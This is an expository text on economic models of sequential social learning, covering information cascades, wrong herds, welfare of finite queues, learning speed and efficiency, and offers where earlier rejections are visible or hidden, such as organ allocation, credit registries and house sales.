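In the two-state model with finitely many actions, whether wrong herds can occur does not depend on the prior, as long as it leaves both states possible. Chen proved that with three states it can depend on the prior. In the counterexample, accepting is again right in states 1 and 3 and refusing is right in state 2, but with different signals. A negative signal of size *x* multiplies the odds of state 1 against state 2 by *x* and leaves the odds of state 3 against state 2 unchanged. A positive signal of size *x* multiplies the odds of state 3 against state 2 by *x* and leaves the odds of state 1 against state 2 unchanged. A signal close to zero is therefore strong evidence against either state 1 or state 3, depending on its sign, but no signal is evidence against both.

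With equal stakes, a person accepts if the odds of state 1 against state 2 and the odds of state 3 against state 2 add up to more than 1. If both odds are at least 1, no signal can bring their sum below 1, so everyone accepts in a cascade. The table shows how beliefs change over three acceptances in a row, starting from two priors outside that region.

| Acceptances so far | Prior 3/14, 8/14, 3/14: both odds | Prior 4/14, 7/14, 3/14: state 1 against 2 | Prior 4/14, 7/14, 3/14: state 3 against 2 |
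|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 0.72 |

From the symmetric prior, each acceptance moves both odds halfway to 1, and each refusal lowers them but keeps them equal. If the true state is 2, the odds are a martingale that starts at 3/8 and ends at either 0 or 1, so they end at 1 with probability 3/8. In that case the queue accepts forever, although refusing is right.

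The asymmetric prior shifts only one fourteenth of the probability from state 2 to state 1. After two acceptances, a positive signal can no longer cause a refusal, but a negative signal close to zero still can. Such signals are equally common in states 2 and 3, so further acceptances leave the odds between those two states at 0.72. If the acceptances continue, the public belief approaches certainty of state 1 but never enters the cascade region. If the true state is 2, someone eventually receives a signal that makes her refuse, which ends the run.

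Chen proved that adequate learning occurs from almost every prior outside the cascade region. The exceptions are priors from which some finite record of actions makes the two odds exactly equal, and these have zero area among all possible priors. From the other priors, people learn which outer state they are in, even though states 1 and 3 have identical payoffs. To rule out state 2 while still giving weight to both outer states, the public belief would have to pass through the cascade region, which it cannot enter.

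A small change in the signals lets wrong herds form without such an exact balance. Chen tilts the probabilities so that the signals causing a refusal favour state 2 over the less likely outer state. Each acceptance then also raises the lower of the two odds, and wrong herds become possible from every prior that leaves all three states possible. A tilt in the opposite direction preserves learning from almost every prior. The cascade regions look much the same in both cases, so knowing where a cascade could persist is not enough to tell whether a queue will reach it.

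The speculators with normal signals and only two actions also risk a wrong herd from every such prior. If the prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, acceptances alone move the belief towards certainty of state 1. But a run of refusals can first bring the probabilities of the two outer states closer together, and acceptances can then move the belief into the cascade region.

In a class of problems that includes many economic applications, whether a queue eventually learns does not depend on the prior. These problems have finitely many actions, each state has one best action, and each action is best over an unbroken range of states. Higher signals also always favour higher states. Chen proved that a queue in this class learns if, for any two states with different best actions, signals can be arbitrarily strong evidence for either state over the other. Otherwise, wrong herds can occur from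 every prior that leaves all states possible.

### No date for learning

These theorems describe the limit of an infinite queue and don't give a position by which people will have learned the truth. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that no data could distinguish signals whose strongest values are extremely rare from signals that lack such values. Yet the theorem predicts complete learning with the first kind of signal and possible wrong herds with the second.

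Suppose each person has a one in a million chance of receiving a signal from the unbounded example and otherwise receives none. The signals are still unbounded, so an infinite queue learns the truth with probability one. In a queue of a thousand people, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody has any evidence.

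## Why eventual learning does not settle the welfare of N people

Even if people in a queue eventually learn the truth, the welfare of the first N depends on how many of them choose badly. Economists measure that welfare in several ways, and the measures can rank the same two queues in opposite orders.

### Measures of welfare

Take a standard sequence with an even prior and a cost of one half, and let *e*(*n*) be the probability that the *n*th person chooses wrongly. Accepting a Low-quality object loses 0.5, and refusing a High-quality one forgoes a gain of 0.5. The *n*th person's expected payoff is therefore 0.25 − 0.5 × *e*(*n*). Five measures follow from these error probabilities:

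- The payoff of the Nth person is 0.25 − 0.5 × *e*(N). It shows how well one person at a given place in the queue does.
- Total surplus for the first N people is 0.25 × N minus half the expected number of errors among them.
- A discounted sum multiplies the *n*th person's payoff by δ to the power *n* − 1, where δ is slightly below 1. The weights may reflect impatience, or a chance of 1 − δ after each person that the queue ends.
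- The limit payoff is the value that the Nth person's payoff approaches as N goes to infinity.
- The expected number of errors in an infinite sequence is the sum of all the *e*(*n*), which may be infinite.

With a cost other than one half, wrong acceptances and wrong refusals would need different weights.

### A queue that never learns and a queue that always does

Queue A follows the binary model. Each signal is correct with probability 0.9, and anyone who is indifferent tosses a coin. In queue B, each person has a 1 per cent chance of seeing proof of the object's quality and otherwise gets no private information. Signals in B are unbounded, and the public belief converges to the truth.

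The first two people in A are each wrong with probability 0.1. Their choices start a wrong cascade with probability 0.055 and cancel with probability 0.09, in which case the process starts again, so

*e*(*n* + 2) = 0.055 + 0.09 × *e*(*n*).

The error probability falls from 0.1 for the first two people to 0.064 for the third and fourth and 0.061 for the fifth and sixth. It settles at 0.055/0.91, or 0.0604, so late people are right about 94 per cent of the time. The expected number of errors among the first N people is very nearly 0.0604 × N + 0.087, where the 0.087 accounts for the extra errors at the start.

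In B, a first person without proof tosses a coin. A second person without proof copies her, because there is a small chance that she had proof. Everyone continues in this way until somebody's proof contradicts the common action. That person switches, and since only someone with proof would do so, everyone after her follows. The *n*th person is therefore wrong only if nobody up to and including her has had proof and the first person's coin fell the wrong way. This gives

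*e*(*n*) = 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ.

The hundredth person is right with probability 0.817 and the five-hundredth with probability 0.997.

The *n*th person is better off in B once 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ falls below 0.0604, or equivalently once 0.99ⁿ falls below 0.1209. This happens when *n* exceeds ln(0.1209)/ln(0.99) ≈ 210.2, so each of the first 210 people is better off in A, and everyone after them is better off in B.

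The expected number of errors among the first N people in B is a geometric sum, 49.5 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ). By the 210th person, B's expected total is about 31 errors higher than A's. After that, the gap shrinks by at most 0.06 of an error per person, so it takes about 600 more people to close. At N = 817, the expected totals are 49.47 errors in A and 49.49 in B. At N = 818, A's total rises to 49.53 while B's barely changes, and B's total is lower from then on.

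| N | Nth person right in A | Nth person right in B | Expected errors among first N in A | Expected errors among first N in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.505 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.940 | 0.548 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 0.940 | 0.817 | 6.1 | 31.4 |
| 500 | 0.940 | 0.997 | 30.3 | 49.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 60.5 | 49.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 604.5 | 49.5 |

For a queue of 500 people, the measures rank A and B differently. The five-hundredth person would prefer to be in B, but the 500 people together do better in A. Their total surplus is about 110 in A and 100 in B, out of a possible 125.

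The discounted sum is higher under A if δ, the weight on each person's payoff relative to the previous person's, is below about 0.9986, and higher under B if δ is above that. If society discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, B is better only if a new person decides more often than about once every ten days. If δ is instead the probability that the queue continues after each person, B is better only if the expected length of the queue exceeds about 718 people.

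The limit payoff is 0.22 in A and 0.25 in B. The expected number of errors in an infinite sequence is infinite in A and 49.5 in B. Both measures favour B, even though a queue of several hundred people would do better in A.

The crossing points depend on how people break ties. If an indifferent person follows her own signal instead of tossing a coin, A's cascade is right with probability 0.988. A is then better for each of the first 369 people, and the total welfare of the first N people is higher under A for N up to 4,041.

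B does badly at first because for a long time there is probably no evidence to pass on, not because people hide what they know. Each of its signals gives either full information or none. Sato and Shimizu (2026), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, proved that with such a mixture each person's expected payoff is the same as if she could see all earlier signals. Once anyone has proof, every later person acts correctly.

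### Why learning from actions slows down

People in a queue can learn slowly even when each of them has useful evidence. The more a person can infer from her predecessors, the less reason she has to rely on her own signal, and the less her successors can learn from her action.

In *Learning from others and herding*, Vives (2009) analysed this effect in a model where people estimate an unknown number. In each period, a large group of new people make estimates, each with one noisy private measurement. Later groups see only the average of each earlier group's estimates, with noise added. The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, so it rises as uncertainty falls. If private measurements have precision *s* and the public information has precision τ, the best estimate puts a weight of *s*/(*s* + τ) on the private measurement. Each group's average estimate then adds precision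 to the public information in proportion to the square of that weight.

When the public estimate's precision τ is large, each period adds precision proportional to 1/τ², so τ grows in proportion to the cube root of the number of periods. The estimate's typical error, 1/√τ, therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of periods, and halving it takes 64 times as many periods. If each group's average private measurement became public with the same noise, halving the error would take only four times as many.

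Beliefs converge to the truth whether or not the average measurements are public, but people's total error is considerably larger when the measurements are not public. Suppose that the prior, the private measurements and the noise all have precision 1. After a thousand periods, the public information has a precision of only about 13, compared with about 1,000 if the average measurements were public. Over the thousand periods, the expected squared errors of one person per period add up to about 100 instead of about 6.

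The same rate appears in a market where traders learn from prices (*How Fast do Rational Agents Learn?*, Vives, 1993). The price reveals information only through people's trades, and learning proceeds at the rate of the sixth root of the number of periods whenever the average precision of private information is finite.

In Vives's estimation model, a person's action is a number that would reveal their evidence if there were no noise. A choice between accepting and refusing is much coarser. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) studies this binary choice with unbounded signals and measures learning by the logarithm of the public odds in favour of the truth. If everyone could see all earlier signals, this logarithm would grow in proportion to the number of people, because each signal adds the same amount on average. The paper proves that when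 people see only actions, the growth is always slower than proportional.

How much learning slows when people see only others' actions, and not their signals, depends on how the signals are distributed. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues found distributions for which the log odds grow as close to proportionally with the number of people as one likes. With normally distributed signals, the log odds grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of people. By that formula, doubling the log odds reached after 100 people would take 100 million people, compared with about 200 if the signals were visible.

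Normal signals, among the most common assumptions in economics and statistics, guarantee complete learning. Yet Hann-Caruthers and colleagues proved that the expected time until people stop making mistakes is infinite with these signals. The chance that the *t*th person is wrong falls roughly no faster than 1/*t*, whereas it would fall exponentially if each person could see all earlier signals.

### When the expected number of errors is finite

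With unbounded signals, the people in a queue make only finitely many errors, but the expected number of errors can be infinite. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) reports that Sørensen gave an example of this in 1996 and conjectured that it happens with every signal distribution. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues disproved the conjecture by showing that the expected time to learn is finite when very strong signals are common enough.

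Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, found the exact dividing line. They call learning *efficient* if the expected total number of errors is finite. A person's *private belief* is the probability she would assign to High quality if she started from even odds and saw only her own signal. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability, before quality is known, that a private belief is at most *x*. If signals treat High and Low symmetrically, learning is efficient exactly when

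∫ 1/*F*(*x*) d*x*, taken from 0 to 1, is finite.

Only values of *x* near zero matter, because 1/*F* is large there. The condition requires that very strong signals not be too rare.

The integral comes from following a run of wrong acceptances. Suppose quality is Low but everyone so far has accepted, and let *u* be the public probability that quality is Low. The next person refuses only if her private belief is below *u*. Very low private beliefs arise almost only when quality is Low, so her chance of refusing is about 2*F*(*u*). If she accepts, *u* falls by a fraction of about 2*F*(*u*). A small fall of d*u* therefore takes about d*u*/(2*u* × *F*(*u*)) acceptances.

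The chance that the wrong run has lasted this long shrinks at each step by the same proportion as *u*, so it is proportional to *u*. Multiplying the number of acceptances by this chance cancels the *u*, and the product is proportional to d*u*/*F*(*u*). Adding this up over all values of *u* down to zero gives the integral.

Queue B meets the condition. A private belief of zero has probability 0.005, so *F* never falls below 0.005 and 1/*F* never exceeds 200. Queue A does not meet the condition because *F* is zero for all beliefs below 0.1.

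For many continuous signals, *F*(*x*) behaves like a power *x*ᵅ near zero, and a higher α means that very strong signals are rarer. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) note in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* that learning is then efficient if α is below 1 and inefficient if it is 1 or more. Learning is also inefficient with normal signals that differ only in their mean, because *F*(*x*) falls towards zero faster than any power of *x*.

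Normal signals can pass the test at one end if quality affects their spread instead of their average. Suppose signals vary more when quality is Low, so an extreme signal in either direction is evidence for Low. The *Supplement to "On the Efficiency of Social Learning"* (Rosenberg and Vieille, 2019) shows that the integral is then finite exactly when the variance under Low quality is more than twice the variance under High.

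### Finite for certain, infinite on average

Uniform private beliefs, with all values between 0 and 1 equally common overall, lie exactly on the boundary. Here *F*(*x*) = *x*, and the integral of 1/*x* near zero is infinite. This is the unbounded example in which each acceptance adds 2 to the public odds of High, so the *k*th person in an unbroken run of acceptances faces a public belief of 1 − 1/(2*k*). If quality is Low, she accepts with a probability equal to the square of that belief. The chance that the first *n* people all wrongly accept is therefore

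(1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × … × (2*n* − 1)/(2*n*))².

This is 0.25 for one person and 0.14 for two. Rosenberg and Vieille show that it approaches 1/(π*n*) as *n* grows, which is about one in 314 for a hundred people.

The probability that the first *n* people are all wrong is about 1/(π*n*), which goes to zero, so the wrong run is certain to end. Its expected length is the sum of these probabilities over all *n*, because the *n*th person lengthens the run only if the first *n* people are all wrong. That sum grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, so the expected length is infinite. Runs of 200 to 400 errors are about half as likely as runs of 100 to 200 but about twice as long, so each range adds about 0.22 to the expected length, as does every further doubling.

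Other wrong runs can begin later, but the expectation is infinite even without them. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues proved that, whatever the signals, the chance of many switches between actions falls exponentially with the number of switches. The infinite expectation therefore comes from a few very long runs.

An infinite expectation need not mean that a large population makes many errors. The opening run alone gives a lower bound on the expected number of errors among the first N people. For an upper bound, suppose each person looked only at her predecessor's action and her own signal. Rosenberg and Vieille calculate that, with uniform beliefs, a person following this rule is wrong with probability *x* − *x*² if her predecessor is wrong with probability *x*. A person who sees the whole record can do at least as well. The first person is wrong with probability 1/4, so the *n*th is wrong with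 probability at most 1/(*n* + 3).

Together, these bounds put the expected number of errors between 2.3 and 5.7 for the first thousand people, between 4.5 and 12.6 for the first million, and between 6.7 and 19.5 for the first billion. Queue B, where learning is efficient, has 49.5 expected errors. Learning is inefficient with uniform beliefs, but they produce fewer expected errors than B in every queue of up to 10²² people.

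The efficient-learning criterion therefore also describes an infinite queue. Unlike complete learning, it accounts for errors made on the way to the truth, but it does not rank sources of evidence for a given N. When the criterion fails badly, the effects appear at smaller N. With α = 2, for example, the expected length of the initial run of wrong choices, counted up to the Nth person, grows in proportion to the square root of N, so it doubles when the population quadruples.

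The expected number of errors can also be arbitrarily large even when learning is efficient. If the chance of proof in B were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, learning would still be efficient, but the expected number of errors would be about 500,000. *On uniform boundedness of sequential social learning* (2019) identifies classes of signals for which a single bound on the expected number of errors covers the whole class.

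Rosenberg and Vieille proved that, under mild conditions, learning is efficient when people see only the previous action if and only if it is efficient when they see the whole record. With uniform beliefs and only the previous action visible, the expected wait for the first correct choice is finite, but the expected total number of errors is infinite because people can start new runs of wrong choices after someone has chosen correctly.

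### When the limit is a good guide

Bikhchandani and colleagues judge average accuracy and welfare in a large population by its late members, because early people are only a small fraction of the total. This is mathematically sound because, if the error probability converges, the average error over the first N people converges to the same value. When two queues have different limits, the one with the lower limit has the higher total surplus once N is large enough. It also has the higher discounted sum if δ is close enough to 1.

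The approach works well for the binary model in which it is used. By the third person, Queue A's accuracy is within half a percentage point of its limit. The average accuracy of its first hundred people is 93.9 per cent, compared with 94.0 in the limit, so ignoring the early people makes little difference.

A hundred people is far too few for B to overtake A in total. If the chance of proof is a small number *q*, that takes about 8.3/*q* people, which is more than eight million when *q* is one in a million. So however large the population is, some queue that learns completely will leave it worse off than A does.

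The limit payoff also doesn't distinguish between sources of evidence that all lead to the truth. When Sato and Shimizu rank sources by limit payoff alone, every unbounded source ranks at least as high as any other source, whatever decision people face. A source that gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of seeing proof therefore ranks at least as high as one that gives each person a signal with accuracy 0.9. Two unbounded sources tie even if one takes a thousand times as long to become useful.

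The limit is therefore the right guide when people face the same choice for much longer than they take to learn which option is better, and when their payoffs matter about equally. This may be true of a choice that millions of people face under stable conditions, but it is not true of a medical treatment that a better one replaces after 500 patients, if evidence about the treatment accumulates as slowly as in B. The limit may also be appropriate when the early people's payoffs are not the concern, for example when a regulator wants to use a long record of choices to decide what to recommend.

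The argument from large numbers also assumes that each additional person has something to gain. In a sequential offer, a single early acceptance decides the outcome for everyone, so the first few decisions do not become a negligible part of total welfare as the queue grows.

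## When earlier rejections are visible

When a donated lung is offered to patients in order until one accepts, the third patient to receive the offer knows that exactly two people have refused it. Her position tells her the whole public history. Unlike in a standard sequence, the public belief that the object is good never rises as the offer moves down the queue. Only refusals can cascade, so the mistake a whole queue can share is refusing a good object.

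### Two refusals are enough

Suppose High and Low quality are equally likely, signals have accuracy 0.8, and accepting costs 0.3. A person then accepts if her odds of High quality are above 3/7, or about 0.43.

The first two people follow their signals, so each refusal reveals a bad signal, and two refusals lower the public odds to 1/16. A good signal would raise the third person's odds only to 1/4, which is still too low for her to accept, so she refuses whichever signal she has. Her refusal therefore reveals nothing about her signal, and everyone after her faces the same public odds and also refuses.

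| Position | Public odds on arrival | Odds after a good signal | What she does | Her expected gain, before the queue starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | Follows her signal | 0.250 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1 | Follows her signal | 0.032 |
| Third and later | 1/16 | 1/4 | Refuses on either signal | 0 |

The queue loses a High-quality object only if the first two people both have bad signals, which has probability 0.2² = 0.04. Someone accepts a Low-quality object unless both have bad signals, so that probability is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Total surplus is

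0.7 × 0.5 × 0.96 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.282.

The surplus is 0.282 whether the queue has two people or sixty. It would be 0.25 with a single person and 0.35 with perfect knowledge of quality. With no evidence it would be 0.20, because the first person would accept at even odds. If the first two of sixty people refuse a High-quality object, about 46 of the remaining 58 will have good signals but refuse anyway.

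The cascade would start just as early at other prices. One good signal cancels one bad signal, so a third person who sees two refusals and gets a good signal has the same evidence as the first person, who refused after one bad signal. The third person therefore refuses too.

Kang, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Counterbalancing Learning and Strategic Incentives in Allocation Markets*, proved this result in a model of organ allocation where people accept if High quality is more likely than Low. If the prior is between one half and the accuracy of a signal, the object goes to whichever of the first two people has a good signal. If the prior is somewhat below one half, everyone refuses after the first refusal, because a good signal would only bring the second person's belief back to the prior, at which she would refuse.

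With a prior of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.8, the outcome in their model is right 83.2 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one person deciding alone. Adding people beyond the second does not raise this figure. Kang and colleagues note that if people start with different priors, more of them may influence the outcome, but still only a finite number.

### What later people could add

In the worked example, total surplus is 0.068 below the ceiling. Lost High-quality objects account for only 0.014 of this, and accepted Low-quality objects for the remaining 0.054. Accepting a Low-quality object is also irreversible, but only one person makes that mistake and nobody copies it. In a standard sequence with the same numbers, if the first person accepted, the public odds would rise to 4 and the next person would accept even with a bad signal. The whole queue would end up accepting a Low-quality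 object with probability 0.24.

In a standard sequence, a person who followed her own signal during a cascade could help those behind her, but in this sequential offer she would help nobody. If the third person accepted on a good signal, the object would have a 20 per cent chance of being High quality, so at a price of 0.3 she would expect to lose 0.1, and the queue would end. If she refused on a bad signal, she would pass on more bad news to people who were going to refuse anyway. Total surplus would fall from 0.282 to 0.274. Later people's good signals are valuable only if several can be combined before anyone takes the object.

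Adding people to the end of the queue cannot reduce total surplus if the price is fixed. Earlier people ignore those behind them, and each new person accepts only if she expects to gain after seeing the complete record. This result depends on her seeing the record. A third person with a good signal would accept if she could not see the two refusals.

Stronger signals can ensure that someone accepts a good object, yet still allow bad ones to be accepted. Take the earlier example of unbounded signals, in which private beliefs range evenly from 0 to 1, the prior is even and the cost is one half. Someone eventually accepts a High-quality object, because strong enough good news can outweigh any number of refusals. But the first person has only her own signal, and she accepts a Low-quality object a quarter of the time. Later people do so more and more rarely, and the total probability that someone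 in an endless queue accepts a Low-quality object is 1 − 2/π, or about 36 per cent. Total surplus rises from 0.125 with one person to about 0.159 in the limit, well below the maximum of 0.25.

### When a refusal says little

Suppose each person in the worked example has a 50 per cent chance of refusing for a personal reason, such as a poor tissue match, and people later in the queue cannot tell why she refused. A refusal then has probability 0.6 if quality is High and 0.9 if it is Low. Each refusal therefore multiplies the public odds by 2/3 instead of 1/4, so the cascade starts with the seventh person instead of the third.

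The delay does not save more High-quality objects, because refusals are also more common. The first six people all refuse a High-quality object with probability 0.6⁶, or 0.047, slightly more than the original 0.04. The probability that someone accepts a Low-quality object rises to 0.47, and total surplus falls to 0.263. If nine in ten people refused for personal reasons, the cascade would not start until the 37th person, but the queue would still lose about 5 per cent of High-quality objects. If people could see the reasons for refusals, they could disregard the personal ones, and surplus in a long queue would return to 0.282.

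People also learn little from a refusal if the person refusing is known to be choosy. Suppose the first two people would accept only if their probability of High quality were above 0.9. A good signal gives only 0.8, so they refuse whatever their signals are. A third person who knows this and has the ordinary cost of 0.3 is in the same position as the first person in the original queue.

Buyers are choosier when the price is high, so a seller can use the price to influence what later buyers infer from a refusal. Taylor (1999), in *Time-on-the-market as a sign of quality*, studied buyers who judge a house partly by how long it has been for sale. Depending on what buyers can observe, the seller may set a very high initial price, so that a failure to sell is weaker evidence of a defect, or a very low one, so that the house sells before buyers start to herd. Taylor also found that sellers of high-quality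 homes do best when inspection results are public.

Employers may make a similar inference about job applicants, reading a gap in a CV as a sign that other employers turned the applicant down. In a field experiment, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2012), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, found that long unemployment reduces callbacks more when the labour market is strong. We would expect this if employers give rejections less weight in a weak market because many good applicants also go without work.

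Other evidence is less favourable to this account. An audit study, *Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed*, found no relationship between callbacks and the length of unemployment. Even where callbacks fall, the harm to applicants may be modest. *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in the Job Finding Rate* estimates that the interviews people lose this way would rarely have led to jobs. Similarly, in the worked example, only one in 17 of the objects that two people have refused is of High quality.

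### Lenders who can see earlier applications

An entrepreneur looking for a loan can negotiate the price, and what she offers the first lender depends on what she expects from later ones. *Sequential credit markets* (Axelson and Makarov, 2026, *Journal of Financial Economics*) studies entrepreneurs who approach privately informed investors one at a time. An earlier draft from 2017 compares markets with and without a credit registry that records how many lenders a borrower has already approached.

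In the draft, a project costs 1 and pays 1 + *X* if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The entrepreneur offers each lender an interest rate *r*. A lender who accepts gains *r* if the project is good and loses 1 if it is bad, so he lends when the odds of a good project are at least 1/*r*. Lenders with weaker signals will accept a higher rate, so a refusal at a higher rate is worse news about the project. The registry shows the number of refusals but not the rates, so later lenders have to guess how bad the news from each refusal was.

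In one of the draft's examples, the signal is low, medium or high, with probabilities 1/12, 5/12 and 1/2 if the project is good, and 1/3 each if it is bad. Suppose there are two lenders, the prior odds are even and *X* is 1, so no rate can exceed 1. At a rate of 2/3, the first lender accepts only on a high signal, and his refusal multiplies the odds by 3/4. At a rate of 0.8, he also accepts on a medium signal, and his refusal multiplies them by 1/4.

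If the second lender thinks the first refused a rate of 2/3, a high signal gives him odds of 9/8, and he will lend at a rate of 8/9. If he thinks the first refused a rate of 0.8, a high signal gives him odds of only 3/8, and he will not lend at any feasible rate.

Either belief can be self-fulfilling. An entrepreneur who expects one refusal to rule out a loan offers the first lender 0.8 to make acceptance more likely, while one who expects a second chance offers 2/3. The second lender guesses correctly in both cases.

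| | Second lender assumes a first offer of 0.8 | Second lender assumes a first offer of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders who might lend | 1 | 2 |
| Good projects funded | 92% | 75% |
| Bad projects funded | 67% | 56% |
| Total surplus | 0.125 | 0.097 |
| Entrepreneur's expected gain | 0.092 | 0.097 |

The entrepreneur prefers having two potential lenders, but total surplus is higher with one. A legal cap on interest rates, set between 0.8 and 8/9, would rule out lending after a refusal and leave only the one-lender case. Axelson and Makarov therefore suggested in the draft that a cap could improve welfare.

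### Who gains from a visible history

At a rate of 0.8, a lender with a medium signal breaks even and one with a high signal expects a profit, which economists call a *rent*. With a registry, lenders can earn rents even when many of them compete. The entrepreneur could hold out for the most optimistic lender, who would lend at the lowest rate, but she cannot prove to later lenders that she was refused only because she asked for a low rate. Axelson and Makarov proved that, if signals are bounded and higher signals are always better news, she therefore offers the first lender terms generous enough to leave him a rent, however many others remain.

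Without a registry, a first-time applicant can distinguish herself by asking for a low rate. Lenders are likely to refuse, but a refusal hurts her less than it would hurt someone with few lenders left to try. In the draft, the entrepreneur raises her offer after each refusal, so lenders can infer from the rate how many refusals she has had. Each refusal is also less damaging, because only very optimistic lenders would have accepted the earlier offers. As the number of lenders grows, their rents disappear.

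Whether the registry improves lending decisions depends on the signals. If the very best signals are the most informative, consulting many lenders helps, and a registry can reduce total surplus by making the entrepreneur settle too early. But suppose a good project always produces a signal in the upper half of the range, while a bad one produces such a signal half the time. A single refusal then proves that the project is bad. With even prior odds and *X* equal to 1, one lender achieves a surplus of 0.25, and the registry ensures that the search ends with that lender.

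An auction in which many lenders bid interest rates would do worse in this case, with the surplus falling towards 0.125 by the draft's formulas. *Informational black holes in financial markets* (Axelson and Makarov, 2023) attributes such losses to the *winner's curse*. A moderately optimistic lender would win only if everyone else thought worse of the project, so he does not bid, and the market loses his information.

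In the draft, the registry has drawbacks because it records refusals without their terms. If it also recorded the rates, the entrepreneur could show that she had been refused only on demanding terms. She would then always prefer having a registry to not having one.

These results apply only where lenders can see earlier applications. Axelson and Makarov say that registries in most developed markets track these applications, but Akkar treats British and American lending as a case where refusals are hidden.

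### From the drafts to the published article

In the December 2016 draft of *Sequential Credit Markets*, Axelson and Makarov (2016) wrote that visible histories often lead to worse lending decisions and lower total surplus. By April 2017 they called the effect on efficiency ambiguous. According to the published abstract, reducing transparency restores competition but may harm efficiency. The drafts are therefore weak evidence that credit registries make lending worse.

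All three versions find that rents survive competition. The published abstract adds that these rents attract too many investors, while too few entrepreneurs enter the market. It also reports that a slightly more skilled investor can get preferential access to deals and outsized returns. Its main conclusion about lending itself is that the market funds too many projects, whereas the drafts put more emphasis on how quickly refusals shut borrowers out.

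A follow-up paper, Axelson and Makarov's *Leveraging to Lend* (2026), explains how visible refusals can lead to too much lending. An entrepreneur and a lender can privately agree on a higher rate, which makes the lender less strict. The projects the lender still refuses are then worse on average. This harms later lenders, but the two parties have no reason to consider that harm. When more screening is socially useful, the best policy is to hold every lender to the same standard. The market's standards instead start too low and rise with each refusal, and the market funds too many bad projects overall.

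Competition can make this problem worse. In the follow-up, lenders can arrange outside funding for part of a loan before they evaluate the project. A lender who does so keeps less of the profit and can offer the entrepreneur a cheaper loan. With many lenders, total rents fall to zero. But rents had discouraged entrepreneurs from offering the high rates that make lenders lax, so lenders fund even more bad projects once rents disappear. Axelson and Makarov conclude that restricting outside funding can raise total surplus, although entrepreneurs benefit from such funding.

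## When earlier rejections are hidden

When an owner takes a house off the market and relists it, buyers cannot tell how many people have already turned it down. Akkar studies total surplus in such markets. A seller visits *n* buyers in random order and sells to the first who agrees to pay a fixed price *c*. No buyer knows her position, but each knows that anyone the seller visited before her refused.

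### What a buyer learns from an offer

Let *r*(H) be the probability that a buyer refuses a High-quality object, and *r*(L) the probability that she refuses a Low-quality one. A buyer is equally likely to hold any of the *n* places in the queue. A High-quality object reaches her with probability 1 if she is first, *r*(H) if she is second, *r*(H)² if she is third, and so on. Averaging over the places gives

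P(offer reaches her, given High) = (1 + *r*(H) + *r*(H)² + … + *r*(H)ⁿ⁻¹) / *n*.

The formula for Low quality is the same with *r*(L). By Bayes' rule, when she receives the offer,

odds of High = prior odds × (1 + *r*(H) + … + *r*(H)ⁿ⁻¹) / (1 + *r*(L) + … + *r*(L)ⁿ⁻¹).

Buyers refuse Low-quality objects more often, so these objects are more likely to reach a given buyer, and an offer is evidence of Low quality. Suppose there are two buyers with signals of accuracy 0.8, each equally likely to be first, and each accepts only on a good signal. A High-quality object reaches a given buyer with probability (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, and a Low-quality one with probability (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. If the prior is even, the offer alone lowers the buyer's probability of High quality from 0.50 to 0.40. She then updates on her own signal and accepts if the resulting probability is above *c*.

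### Why there can be several equilibria

A buyer's belief depends on how readily the others refuse, which depends on their own beliefs. An *equilibrium* is a rule for accepting and a belief on receiving an offer, such that the belief is correct if everyone else follows the rule, and the rule is best for anyone who holds the belief. Akkar considers equilibria in which all buyers follow the same rule, and proves that at least one always exists.

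There may be more than one equilibrium. In Akkar's example, the prior is 0.5, signals have accuracy 0.8, the cost is 0.2 and there are two buyers. If both accept whatever their signals, the seller never reaches the second buyer. An offer is then not bad news, and a buyer with a bad signal has a probability of 0.2, just enough to accept. If both accept only on good signals, an offer is bad news, and a bad signal lowers the probability to 0.14, which is below the cost, so they are right to refuse. The same two equilibria exist at any cost between 0.143 and 0.2.

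Total surplus is 0.30 if the buyers accept everything and 0.348 if they are selective. Akkar proves that the more selective of two equilibria never has the lower surplus. The outcomes differ only for objects that every buyer refuses in the more selective equilibrium. Each buyer refuses such an object when she only suspects that others have refused it. She would think even less of it if she knew that they all had, so leaving it unsold avoids a loss on average.

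### More buyers and less surplus

With the same cost of 0.3 as in the case of visible refusals, there is only one equilibrium. A buyer refuses after a bad signal, because her probability is then at most 0.2, and accepts after a good signal, because it is then at least 0.5. The table shows what happens as the number of buyers grows.

| Buyers | Belief in High on receiving an offer | Belief after a good signal | High-quality object sells | Low-quality object sells | Total surplus |
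|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 80% | 20% | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 96% | 36% | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 99% | 49% | 0.274 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 100% | 67% | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 100% | 89% | 0.216 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 0.200 |

The second buyer adds 0.032 to total surplus, as she does when refusals are visible. With visible refusals, surplus would then stay at 0.282, because the third buyer and everyone after her would refuse. When refusals are hidden, these later buyers still accept on good signals, but almost every High-quality object has already sold by then, so most of what they buy is Low quality. With five buyers, total surplus is slightly lower than with one. As the number of buyers grows, it approaches 0.20, which is what buyers would get with no private evidence.

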